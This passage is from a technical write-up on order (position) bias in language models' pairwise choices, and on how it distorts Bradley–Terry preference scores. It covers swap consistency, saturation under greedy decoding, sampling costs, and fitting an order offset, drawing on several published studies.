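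Swap consistency avoids this problem because it is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same option in both presentation orders. However, it also falls when sampled answers vary for other reasons. The invented model from the earlier sections has no order bias and picks writing a poem over debugging a program 73% of the time. If it compares them once in each order, it picks the same task both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, which could be mistaken for evidence of order bias.

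A researcher can check this with repetition consistency, the share of pairs on which the model picks the same option when it gets the same prompt twice. In this example it is also 61%, so swapping the tasks made no difference. Suppose instead that the model picks the poem 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Swap consistency drops to 50%. Repetition consistency is 79% with the poem first and 50% with the poem second, or about 65% on average. The difference of about 15 percentage points is due to order.

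If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing an option when it comes first and second, and the answers are independent, then for any one pair

repetition consistency − swap consistency = (p₁ − p₂)².

Swap consistency is insensitive to small biases because the effect of order is squared. If order moves a choice by 10 percentage points, swap consistency falls by only one percentage point. Under greedy decoding, repetition consistency is close to 100%, so the researcher can attribute nearly every reversal to order.

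### How often order decides the answer

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Every pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 runs with stored data on how often the model picked the first text, that rate ranged from 10.9%, for GPT-3.5 on film summaries by GPT-4, to 92.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions by Mixtral.

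In the median run, the model picked the same position in both orders for 40% of the items. This share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs. Each order normally appeared only once per item, so random sampling may account for some of these cases. A model that picked at random would choose the same position twice for half of the items. But randomness cannot explain why some models chose the first option close to 10% or 90% of the time.

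Order bias changed the measured preferences. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, position decided its choice on 72% of the items. The model chose its own text in 63% of all answers, but in 83% of the items where it picked the same text in both orders. Across the 27 runs, excluding the items decided by position changed the share for model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by up to 42.4.

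Nor was the bias stable. GPT-3.5 made one set of film comparisons twice on the same day, with first-choice rates of 11% and 49%.

Newer models have the problem too. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found large biases in several. They set the threshold for strong bias at 200 points on the Elo scale used in chess, or 1.15 in log-odds. At that threshold, a model picks the option in its favoured position 76% of the time when the two options are equally attractive. About a third of the models exceeded the threshold and were excluded, which left 14 for the experiment with everyday questions and 13 for the one with job tasks.

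The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. Buchanan and Foster repeated their test with identical investments under three wordings: their main prompt, a compact table, and a neutral rephrasing. These are the average shares of the less favoured letter for four of the seven open-weight models:

| Model | Main prompt | Compact table | Neutral rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 36% | 15% |
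| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 14B | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

An unbiased model would choose each position 50% of the time in every case. The compact table greatly reduced Ministral's order bias but increased Gemma 2's, so a researcher can't rely on a study of one model to choose the best wording for another.

Buchanan and Foster found that order bias grew when the four models they tested reasoned in writing before answering. They estimated how much being listed first adds to an option's log-odds. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 and from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.30 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Reasoning also made all four models respond more strongly to return, but in each case the bias grew by a larger factor.

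Training can remove most of the bias. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on investment choices, with penalties for treating identical options differently and for failing to reverse the log-odds when the options swapped places. The less favoured letter's share of choices rose from 42% to over 49%, which suggests that order bias is learned and not unavoidable in such models. Retraining is of little use for measuring a model's preferences, however, because it may change them. Here that was intended, since the same training also gave the model a new attitude to risk.

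### Robust, fragile and indifferent choices

Order bias does no harm when a model has no preference between two options. Yin and colleagues asked whether order affects only these ties or can also override a preference.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on colours for a child's room and on résumés for four professions. For each kind of option, they made four quality tiers and checked that the models tended to prefer the higher of two neighbouring tiers. They then chose two options within each tier between which the model had no consistent preference, so the pairs were deliberately close. Each colour pair appeared 50 times in each order, and the résumés gave 192 comparisons per model and tier. They later repeated the colour test with Claude 4 Sonnet.

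The table shows the first-choice rates at temperature 1, in percent:

| Options | Model | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours | Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours | Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Résumés | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
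| Résumés | Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés | Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

All the models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two bad ones, though they switched from first to second at different levels of quality. The résumés are better evidence for this pattern than the colours, because each colour figure comes from a single pair. Overall, order affected the choice of résumé more than the candidates' gender did.

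A fixed preference for one position cannot explain this switch. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard from its training data, overvaluing options above the standard and undervaluing those below it. It is unclear how this would explain why GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle of three options.

To tell ties from overridden preferences, the researchers compared answers at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and temperature 1, always with both orders equally often. At temperature 1, a preference can show up in the totals even if the most probable answer always follows position. They distinguish three classes:

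- **Robust:** at temperature 0 the model picks the same option in both orders, and at temperature 1 it picks that option more than half the time.
- **Fragile:** at temperature 0 the model's answer follows position, so each option wins half the time, but at temperature 1 one option wins more often.
- **Indifferent:** at temperature 0 the answer follows position, and at temperature 1 the options win equally often.

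At temperature 0, each of the three original models picked the same position in at least 98% of the comparisons for every colour pair. No pair was robust, as expected from how the researchers chose the pairs. At temperature 1, with 600 answers per pair, one colour won significantly more often than the other in eight of twelve cases, and one résumé did so in five of twelve.

Llama 3 8B had the clearest preferences. It chose one mediocre résumé over another 66% of the time, and hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. At temperature 0, it still picked burgundy whenever that colour was in the favoured position. This is the evidence that order can make a model choose a strictly inferior option.

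"Inferior" here means inferior judging by the model's own choices. Both résumés came from the same tier, and nobody established that one candidate was better. The 600 answers for each colour pair came from only two prompts, so the tests rule out sampling noise but not an effect of the prompts' wording. The p-values for the colours appear to be one-sided, and two-sided tests would leave seven significant results instead of eight. These limitations don't undermine the strongest cases, which are far beyond chance. But the researchers looked for close pairs, so the share of fragile preferences among them is a poor guide to how common such preferences are in a typical set of options.

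### When the options are further apart

Buchanan and Foster tested both easy and close choices between investments. They sorted pairs of investments into three types. In the easy pairs, one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. In the trade-off pairs, the investment with the higher return also had the higher risk. In the balanced pairs, the two investments were about equally attractive given each model's estimated attitude to risk. They showed each of seven open-weight models 180 pairs of each type, in both orders. They read the models' logits directly, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

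| Type of pair | Average strength of preference (log-odds) | Pairs decided by order |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.1 | 0% |
| Trade-off | 4.2 | 14% |
| Balanced | 1.8 | 42% |

Order decided none of the 1,260 easy pairs. Among the balanced pairs, it decided between 27% (Gemma 2) and 59% (Llama 3.1 70B).

In the appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper, the model's choice depended on the order of the options in one in seven trade-off pairs, where the investments differed in both return and risk. This contradicts their claim in the main text that models show the bias only when the two investments are identical, and that it therefore has no economic consequence.

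The two studies are consistent. Order can override a preference, as Yin and colleagues found, but only if the preference is weaker than the bias. In a ranking, order bias therefore rarely puts a clear favourite below a clear loser, but it often changes the order of options with similar scores.

How similar two options must be for order to decide between them depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini's 98% first-choice rate on the best colours corresponds to a bias of about 3.9 in log-odds if it likes both colours equally. A bias of that size could make the model usually reject an option listed second, even if it would otherwise choose that option 95% of the time.

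### An additive model of order bias

The simplest way to include order bias in the Bradley–Terry model is to add a constant to the log-odds:

log-odds of choosing i = s_i − s_j + b, if i comes first,

log-odds of choosing i = s_i − s_j − b, if i comes second.

The constant b is the order offset, which is positive if the model favours the first option and negative if it favours the second. When "A" always comes first, b is the sum of the position effect q and the label effect r. For the poem that won 88% of comparisons in first place and 50% in second, the score gap and the offset are both 1, since the log-odds of winning are 1 + 1 = 2 in first place and 1 − 1 = 0 in second.

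Yin and colleagues' classes correspond to different sizes of the gap between the two options' scores. Under greedy decoding, the model picks whichever option has positive log-odds. If the gap is larger in magnitude than the offset, the same option wins in both orders and the preference is robust. If it is smaller but not zero, the preference is fragile. If it is zero, the model is indifferent.

For example, in one of their colour pairs, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Pale Linen" over "Oyster" 64% of the time, and chose whichever colour came first 20% of the time. These figures imply that it picked Pale Linen in about 34% of trials when it came first and 94% when it came second. The log-odds are −0.7 and 2.7, which give a score gap of about 1.0 and an offset of about −1.7. The offset is larger than the gap, so the preference is fragile. Without order bias, Pale Linen would win about 74% of the time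 with a gap of 1.0, so the pooled figure of 64% understates the preference. These values are rough because the first-choice rate comes from only 100 trials.

The additive model can fit any single pair, because two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can always be written as one gap and one offset. But it assumes that the same offset b applies to every pair, and the evidence is against that. No constant offset can describe a model that always picks the first of two strong résumés and the second of two weak ones. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs of investments with random ones, the average offset of Qwen 3 8B went from 0.30 to about −1. They estimated an offset of 1.38 for Qwen 3 14B, which would give the less favoured letter 20% of the probability when the investments are identical, but it got about 0.05%.

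An offset that varies between pairs causes limited error if the researcher has the log-odds for both orders of every pair, because the researcher can then calculate each pair's offset separately. It causes more error when many pairs appear in only one order and the correction uses a shared value.

The additive model also assumes that order does not change the gap between the options. A language model might instead give less weight to the content of whichever option comes second, so the same difference in quality would count for more in one order than in the other. A pattern across many pairs could reveal this, but a single pair cannot, because its two log-odds, one for each order, always fit the additive model.

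An estimate of b applies only to one model, prompt and set of options. Wording, written reasoning and even a second run on the same day can change b, so researchers need to estimate it from the same choices they use to estimate the scores.

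## How order bias turns counted letters into ties

Counterbalancing cancels order bias only in the log-odds. The offset b raises an option's log-odds in one presentation order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. The letter readout instead averages written letters, which show which option won but not how close the choice was. If b is large, the model writes the letter of the favoured place in nearly every trial, whatever the two options are. Averaging over both orders then removes the direction of the bias, but also most of the information about the preference.

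### The threshold under greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, a pair ties exactly when the size of its score gap, |s_i − s_j|, is smaller than the size of the offset, |b|, because each option then wins in one of the two orders. With b = 4, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3.9 produce the same record.

Among the four invented tasks, three pairs have a gap of 1, two have a gap of 2, and the poem and sorting a list have a gap of 3. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry fit makes of them when ties count as half wins:

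| Offset b | Pairs that do not tie | Poem | Debugging | Summary | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 6 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 6 | 1.38 | 0.66 | −0.66 | −1.38 |
| 0.5 | 6 of 6 | no finite scores | | | |

With b = 4, order determines every answer, so all six pairs tie and all four tasks get the same score. This is saturation, and the scores give no ranking even though the model has clear preferences. With b = 2.5, only the poem and sorting are far enough apart to avoid a tie, so debugging and summarizing get the same score. With b = 1.5, neighbouring tasks still tie, but the fit ranks all four correctly because it uses their results against the other tasks.

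The last row shows the opposite problem. Without ties, the poem wins every comparison and its fitted score grows without limit. Under greedy decoding, the sizes of the fitted gaps depend only on which pairs tie. Halving every true score and the offset would leave the model's letters, and therefore the fit, unchanged, so the scores for b = 1.5 are close to the true ones by chance.

Fitting software gives no warning of saturation. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses a typical procedure. It ranks research proposals with the MM algorithm, counts a tie as half a win for each proposal, and stops when no strength changes by more than one part in 100 million. If every pair ties, the equal starting values already meet this condition, so the program would report normal convergence after one round.

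*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for amenities. In its tests, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no order bias. If each pair of options were shown equally often in both orders, every pair would tie for Llama, and asking more questions in the same format would not break the ties.

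### What sampling recovers, and at what cost

Sampling preserves some of the signal, because the model occasionally picks the option in the unfavoured place, and does so more often when it likes that option better. These are the probabilities of choosing the higher-scoring task at temperature 1 with b = 4:

| Score gap | Listed first | Listed second | Average of both orders | Without order bias |
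|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.520 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.558 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.269 | 0.634 | 0.953 |

The better task wins almost every time when it comes first, whatever the gap between the two tasks. When it comes second, it wins 5%, 12% or 27% of the time, depending on the gap, so nearly all the evidence about the size of the gap comes from this order.

To calculate how many samples a pair needs, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities in the two orders and n the number of samples per order. The standard error of the averaged choice rate is

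√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (2√n).

With n samples per order, the standard error for a gap of 1 is 0.114/√n, and the averaged rate differs from one half by only 0.020. That difference reaches two standard errors at about 125 samples per order, compared with 8 if there were no order bias. A gap of 2 needs 32 samples per order and a gap of 3 needs 11, though the formula is only approximate for so few samples.

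When b is large, the number of samples needed per order grows roughly in proportion to e^b. One more unit of bias multiplies it by about 2.7, so a gap of 1 needs about 335 samples per order at b = 5 and about 900 at b = 6.

Ten samples per prompt, the number Mazeika and colleagues use in most experiments, would usually be too few to detect a gap of 1 at b = 4. The model has a 58% chance (0.993¹⁰ × 0.953¹⁰) of naming the first option in all twenty answers, which would give the same record as greedy decoding.

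Fitting all the pairs together requires fewer samples per pair, because each task's results against the other tasks also help estimate its score. If the researcher compares total wins across all six pairs, about 39 samples per order are enough to separate any two neighbouring tasks by two standard errors. The design from the first section has 40 samples per order, ten for each of four wordings, which is just enough if wording makes no difference.

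The researcher also has to keep the two orders separate when calculating the uncertainty. The model's answers are almost fixed once the order is known, so the averaged rate varies much less than it would if each answer were a coin flip. Applying the usual coin-flip formula to a pooled result of 52% therefore overstates the uncertainty, and gives a required sample size of about 1,200 per order instead of 125. A bootstrap that resamples within each order avoids this error.

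Raising the temperature can help, even though it adds randomness. Both the gap and the offset are divided by the temperature, so at temperature 2 the gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the offset falls to 2. The averaged rate rises from 0.520 to 0.553, and the required number of samples falls from 125 to 78 per order. At temperature 3 the required number rises again to about 110, because the preference is too weak relative to the sampling noise. A higher temperature also makes invalid answers more likely. Yin and colleagues include the temperature setting among their remedies for order effects.

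### Averaging shrinks small gaps the most

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give a general formula for this loss. Their method uses language models to judge answers and separates each judge's order bias from its preferences. Let p be the probability of choosing option i without order bias, and p_avg the average of its probabilities in the two orders. Then

p_avg − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − t²)/(1 − u²t²),

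where u = tanh(d/2) and t = tanh(b/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. It appears here because σ(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(x/2), and the formula follows from the addition rule for tanh.

The fraction on the right is the attenuation factor. If b is not zero, it lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any two options with different scores. Averaging therefore moves every preference towards one half, but the option with the higher score still wins more than half of the comparisons between the two on average. The direction of each pair is therefore correct if there is enough data and the additive model holds.

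The factor depends on the gap as well as the offset. With b = 4 it is 0.09 for a gap of 1, 0.15 for a gap of 2 and 0.30 for a gap of 3, and it approaches 1 when the gap is much larger than the offset. Averaging therefore weakens the signal most for close pairs, where it is already weakest.

This uneven shrinkage also breaks the rule that log-odds add up. The table converts the averaged choice rates back to log-odds:

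| Score gap | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2.5 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.61 | 1.44 | 0.55 |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for a gap of 3 must be three times the log-odds for a gap of 1. With b = 4, the log-odds of the averaged probability are 0.55 for a gap of 3, but three times the value for a gap of 1 is only 0.24. Cai and colleagues prove that if b is not zero and the data include three options that have all been compared with one another, then for nearly all true scores no set of fitted scores can reproduce the averaged probabilities exactly. This is because the curve from true gap to averaged log-odds is not a straight line. Its slope is 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) near zero, which is 0.07 for b = 4, and approaches 1 for very large gaps.

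They add that the misfit can still be mild. For a small offset, the averaged log-odds are approximately d − (b²/2) tanh(d/2), so the error grows with the square of b. In the column for b = 1, the three values are close to a rescaling of the true gaps. Even with b = 4, a fit to the expected results of all six pairs gives scores of 0.21, 0.06, −0.06 and −0.21, which are in the right order but span about a seventh of the true range. The fit predicts that the poem will beat sorting 61% of the time, against an averaged rate of 63%. Few data sets are large enough to show such a difference.

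The misfit matters more when the researcher asks about only some of the pairs. If the data contain only the three neighbouring pairs, the fit puts the poem 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 above sorting, whereas a direct comparison would put it 0.55 above. This can change the ranking. If a fifth task has a true score of 1.0 and is compared only with sorting, its true gap of 2.5 averages to log-odds of 0.37. The fit therefore ranks it above the poem, although its true score is 0.5 lower. More samples would not correct this error. Adaptive designs shrink the overall range the most because they deliberately choose close pairs.

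Averaged results are also hard to compare if the offset varies between pairs. With an offset of 4, the poem beats sorting 63% of the time. If the offset were only 1 for debugging and sorting, debugging would beat sorting 84% of the time and look stronger than the poem.

Žatuchin's data show this kind of distortion. Position decided 72% of the items when Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, but 26% on average in the comparison cases. In the averaged data, the share for the model-written text was 19.5 percentage points lower when Llama judged its own work, which would suggest a bias against its own writing. Among items that position did not decide, the share was 1.9 points higher.

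However, dropping the items that position decided does not recover the true choice rate. Suppose the model gives one sampled answer in each order. When the two answers agree, the log-odds that they favor option i are the sum of the log-odds in each order, (d + b) + (d − b) = 2d. This removes the offset b but doubles the apparent preference, so a gap of d = 1 appears as 88% instead of 73%. With that gap and b = 4, the two answers would agree only about 5% of the time.

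All these results assume that the offset adds to the log-odds. Laurito and colleagues, whose experiment Žatuchin reanalysed, use a different assumption in *AI-AI Bias* (2024). Their example is a model that takes the first text 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20% of cases, chooses the model-written text nine times out of ten. Its overall rate for model-written text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%. The bias shrinks every preference's distance from 50% by a factor of five, so no option can win more than 60% of its comparisons, however much the model prefers it. Greedy decoding would always pick the first text, so every pair would tie. Buchanan and Foster's easy investment choices fit the additive assumption better, because order decided none of them, and under that assumption a strong enough preference overcomes the bias.

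### Does an order-decided pair show indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that these ties are a correct record of the model's preferences. A model with no preference may have learned to write "A" every time. Averaging turns this habit into an even split, which is how a random utility model such as Thurstone's represents indifference.

The paper's most intuitive evidence is a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o picks the money in both orders when the amount is $10,000 and the car in both orders when it is $1,000, but at $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders. The paper also shows that among pairs without a clear winner, the bias tends to go the same way for a given model, towards "A" for GPT-4o and towards "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Order effects are rarer in larger models. For many models, values fitted to the averaged data predict held-out choices much better than values fitted without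 averaging.

An additive offset b would produce most of the same results even if the model were not indifferent. As the amount of money rises, the gap between money and car moves from below −|b| to above |b|, and order decides every choice in between. The example shows that GPT-4o's point of indifference lies between $1,000 and $10,000, but not that it is $3,000. A constant offset would also push all close pairs in the same direction. Averaging should improve the predictions whatever causes the order effect, because one value per outcome cannot predict an answer that depends on which outcome comes first.

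Results from a single pair cannot distinguish between two explanations of order bias. With b = 4, the model picks the poem over debugging in 99.3% of trials when the poem comes first and 4.7% when it comes second. A preference of 1 and an offset of 4 would produce these percentages. So would a model that picks the first task out of indifference in 94.6% of trials, prefers the poem in 4.7% and prefers debugging in 0.7%.

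Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *BayesJudge*. Forced choices alone cannot show how often a judge sees two answers as equal. Suppose a judge picks answer A in a share q of forced choices. This is consistent with any share of ties v from 0 up to, but not including, 1, where the judge truly prefers A with probability (1 − v)q and B with probability (1 − v)(1 − q). With q = 60%, for example, the judge might see no ties at all, or might see ties 90% of the time and prefer A in 6% of cases and B in 4%.

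This proof assumes that the choices contain no information about ties. The researchers reach the same conclusion for judges who resolve each tie at random, with an unknown probability of picking A. They tested it on 1,000 simulated comparisons, a fifth of them designed as ties. When the simulated judges could report a tie, the estimates converged on the true tie probabilities. When they had to choose at random instead, the estimated probability of a tie was still about 0.1 too low after 1,000 comparisons, and the error in the underlying tie parameter was about ten times as large.

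Asking in both orders would reveal the share of ties only if we assume that the model always picks the first option in a tie and has no other order bias. The share of ties would then equal p₁ − p₂. But whether the model has another order bias is the question in dispute.

Yin and colleagues found fragile preferences, and Buchanan and Foster's data include trade-offs that were decided by order. Both findings are evidence that a tie doesn't always mean indifference. Buchanan and Foster still conclude that order affects the strength of a preference much more than its direction, and that the instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

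*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) supports the view that close options are the most vulnerable to order bias. The paper tests models on choices from lists, including lists of 20 options. It also tests them on each option alone, which gives an estimate of their beliefs that is free of order effects. Order mostly affects which of its few highest-ranked options a model chooses. These options are close, but not necessarily equal.

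If indifference caused the whole order effect, the bias would fade as preferences became clearer. If the bias were a constant offset, it would stay the same size but stop changing which option wins. Buchanan and Foster found that the bias varies with the investments on offer in several models, though in different ways. For Qwen 3 14B, it favours the first option across the whole range of returns and risks and weakens as the average risk rises. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is nearly constant. Neither explanation is likely to hold for every model.

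A researcher can test for indifference by checking whether the ties are consistent. A model that is truly indifferent between the poem and debugging, and between debugging and sorting, should also be indifferent between the poem and sorting. In the example with b = 2.5, the first two pairs tie, but the poem beats sorting in both orders. Decision theorists call this pattern a semiorder, in which differences below some threshold appear as ties but can add up to a difference above it.

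Another test is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o values the car at exactly $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car and choose the money in both orders. If its choice still follows the order at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, the ties can't all mean that it values the money and the car equally, unless it is also indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000. Offering a neutral answer gives more direct evidence of indifference, though models may use it to avoid choosing.

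Without such tests, a tie under greedy decoding means only that the score gap is smaller than |b|. If b = 0.5, then without order bias the model would choose the better option at most 62% of the time, so treating the pair as a tie does little harm. If b = 4, that limit rises to 98%, so the tie could hide a strong preference.

### Warning signs in the data

Saturated data and data from an indifferent model can give nearly the same scores, but the individual answers usually differ. The table compares the four tasks without order bias, the same tasks with b = 4, and a model that picks at random. Each prompt gets ten samples at temperature 1, and the percentages are expected averages over the six pairs.

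| Measure | No order bias | b = 4 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | 72% | 11% | 50% |
| Repetition consistency | 72% | 91% | 50% |
| Pairs split exactly 10–10 | 1% | 40% | 18% |
| Range of the fitted scores | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0 |

Low swap consistency is the clearest sign of order bias. Random answers agree across the two orders half of the time, and any stable preference raises that share, so a value well below 50% means that many of the answers depend on order. High repetition consistency confirms this. *Consider, Then Choose* reports the complement of swap consistency, the flip rate, which is the percentage of questions whose answer changes when the researcher shuffles the options.

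Many results at exactly 50% also suggest that the two orders are cancelling each other out, because twenty random answers split 10–10 less than a fifth of the time. The researcher can confirm this by looking at each order separately. Random answers would give roughly 5–5 in both orders, while saturation gives 10–0 in one and 0–10 in the other. A table that stores only the combined wins doesn't contain this information. Under greedy decoding, every tie is an exact split, so the share of exact splits is the share of pairs that order decided.

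Scores bunched near zero are weaker evidence of saturation, because a high temperature, a model with few preferences or a set of very similar options can also produce them. A strong prior can too, but the researcher can rule this out by weakening the prior and refitting. Bunched scores point to saturation only if swap consistency is also low.

None of these measures can distinguish true indifference from full saturation. If a truly indifferent model always wrote "A", its swap consistency would be 0% and every pair would split evenly, as in a fully saturated data set. Telling the two cases apart requires either the tests for indifference described above or a readout that records more than the letter.

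Order bias can also vary within a dataset, so researchers should check different parts of the data separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies choices between short-term and long-term options, reports swap consistency for 30 models at ten time horizons and describes values below 10% as catastrophic order bias. The bias peaks at different horizons in different model families, and for the Claude models it is strongest at 20 to 50 years. An average over all the horizons could look acceptable even if order decided most of the answers at some of them.

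## Estimating order bias as part of the fit

A researcher can also measure order bias instead of cancelling it, by fitting the order offset b together with the scores. Statisticians do the same in sport, where they add a constant to the home team's log-odds because the home team wins more often than the two teams' strengths would predict. Davidson and Beaver added a term for the order within a pair to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and Cai and colleagues apply it to language models, where the option listed first corresponds to the home team.

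### The likelihood with an offset

Let m_ij be the number of answers to prompts that list option i first and option j second, and let f_ij be the number of those answers that choose i. Under the additive model, the log-odds of choosing i in these prompts are s_i − s_j + b. The log-likelihood, leaving out a constant, is

ℓ = Σ [f_ij (s_i − s_j + b) − m_ij ln(1 + e^(s_i − s_j + b))], summed over all ordered pairs i, j.

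At the maximum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins, as in the ordinary model. The predicted number of answers naming the option shown first also equals the actual number.

The log-likelihood is still concave, so standard software can fit it. The offset is simply the constant in the logistic regression described earlier. The MM algorithm also works. In terms of strengths, the offset multiplies the strength of the first option by θ = e^b, so that

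P(i over j, with i first) = θg_i/(θg_i + g_j).

Each round updates the strengths while θ stays fixed, and then updates θ:

new g_i = W_i ÷ Σ_j [θm_ij/(θg_i + g_j) + m_ji/(g_i + θg_j)],

new θ = (number of answers naming the first option) ÷ Σ [m_ij g_i/(θg_i + g_j)].

If every pair appears equally often in both orders, adding the offset cannot change the ranking. An option with a higher score then has more expected wins whatever the value of b, so the fit ranks the options by total wins with or without the offset.

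Including an offset changes the gaps between scores. For the four invented tasks with b = 4, a fit without an offset compressed the scores to about a seventh of their true range, while a fit with an offset recovers the true scores from the same expected results. The offset can also change the ranking when some pairs are missing. For example, it would correct the position of the misplaced fifth task in the previous section.

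### Which designs can separate the offset from the scores

An option may win often because the model prefers it or because the researcher usually lists it first. Cai and colleagues prove that the researcher can tell these explanations apart if and only if a chain of comparisons connects all the options and at least one cycle of comparisons has order signs that do not cancel.

A cycle is a path from option to option that ends where it began. Each step has a sign: +1 if it leaves the option listed first and −1 if it leaves the option listed second. The score differences around a cycle add up to zero, so the log-odds add up to b times the sum of the signs. If the signs don't add up to zero, the log-odds determine b.

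Suppose the researcher uses three prompts, which list the poem before debugging, debugging before summarizing, and the poem before summarizing. The log-odds of choosing the first task are 1 + b, 1 + b and 2 + b. Now take the cycle from the poem to debugging, to summarizing and back to the poem, and give each step a sign of +1 if it follows the listed order and −1 if it reverses it. The signs are +1, +1 and −1. Adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third leaves the order bias b, even though no pair appeared in both orders. Any cycle with an odd number of steps works, because an odd number of +1s and −1s cannot add up to zero.

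Now suppose the researcher compares the poem and summarizing only with debugging and sorting, and always lists the poem or summarizing first. The only cycle has four steps, with signs +1, −1, +1 and −1, which cancel. An offset of 1 would therefore produce the same answers as having no offset and scoring the poem and summarizing one point higher each. A study that compares model-written texts only with human-written ones, and always lists the model's text first, has the same flaw, and more data would not fix it.

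A single pair shown in both orders is enough to identify b in a connected design, because adding the log-odds of choosing the first option across the two orders cancels the gap and leaves 2b. It may not be enough to estimate b well. If the gap and the offset are both 1 and the model answers ten times in each order, the standard error of b is about 0.6. If the other comparisons contain no cycle, this error carries over to every gap measured in only one order.

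### Why this helps when orders are unbalanced

Suppose the researcher asks about all six pairs of tasks, but always lists the lower-scoring task first. These are the scores from a fit that ignores order:

| True offset b | Poem | Debugging | Summary | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

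With b = 2, the advantage of being listed first cancels the differences between the tasks, and with b = 3 the ranking is reversed. Given enough data, a fit with an offset recovers the true scores in all four rows. With b = 2 and 80 answers per pair, the estimated offset has a standard error of about 0.25.

PandaLM, a benchmark of chatbot answers with human preference labels, was this lopsided, because it originally presented each pair in only one order. Cai and colleagues collected judgments in both orders for PandaLM and two similar benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. They asked 22 language models to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and dropped one model that called more than half of the pairs ties. The other 21 gave over 410,000 judgments. The options in the fit were the chatbots that had written the answers, which numbered 20, 6 and 5 in the three benchmarks. The fitted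 offsets differed in size and direction from judge to judge, and broadly matched how often each judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.

To test unbalanced orders, the researchers took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept all their judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the other. They then combined the judges' scores with a small number of human judgments and measured how well the result predicted other human choices. Predictions from a pooled fit that ignored order became much worse, and worse still after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time. Predictions from fits with offsets remained stable on all three benchmarks.

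The paper's simulations test whether a fit has recovered a judge's own preferences. They are a more direct test than predicting human choices, because the true offsets are known. With four judges and ten options, the typical error in the estimated offsets fell from 0.37 with 400 judgments to 0.11 with 12,800. Most of the true offsets were between 0.3 and 1.2 in size.

These simulations also included variation between pairs that the scores could not explain. As a result, confidence intervals that treated every answer as independent were too narrow, and they got worse as the data grew. When the researchers treated all of a judge's answers about one pair, in either order, as a single cluster, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. The same theory provides tests of whether a judge has any order bias and whether two judges have the same offset.

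### When every answer names the first option

The offset cannot recover preferences that left no trace in the answers. Suppose the model names the first option every time, in both orders of every pair. The log-likelihood becomes

ℓ = −Σ m_ij ln(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j + b))).

If the model always picks the option shown first, the log-likelihood rises towards its upper limit of zero as b, the bias towards that position, grows. This happens whatever the scores are. For two options with one answer in each order and b = 4, the log-likelihood is −0.036 if the scores are equal and −0.055 if they differ by 1. With b = 10, both values are above −0.0002. There is therefore no finite estimate of b, and in the limit every ranking fits the answers equally well.

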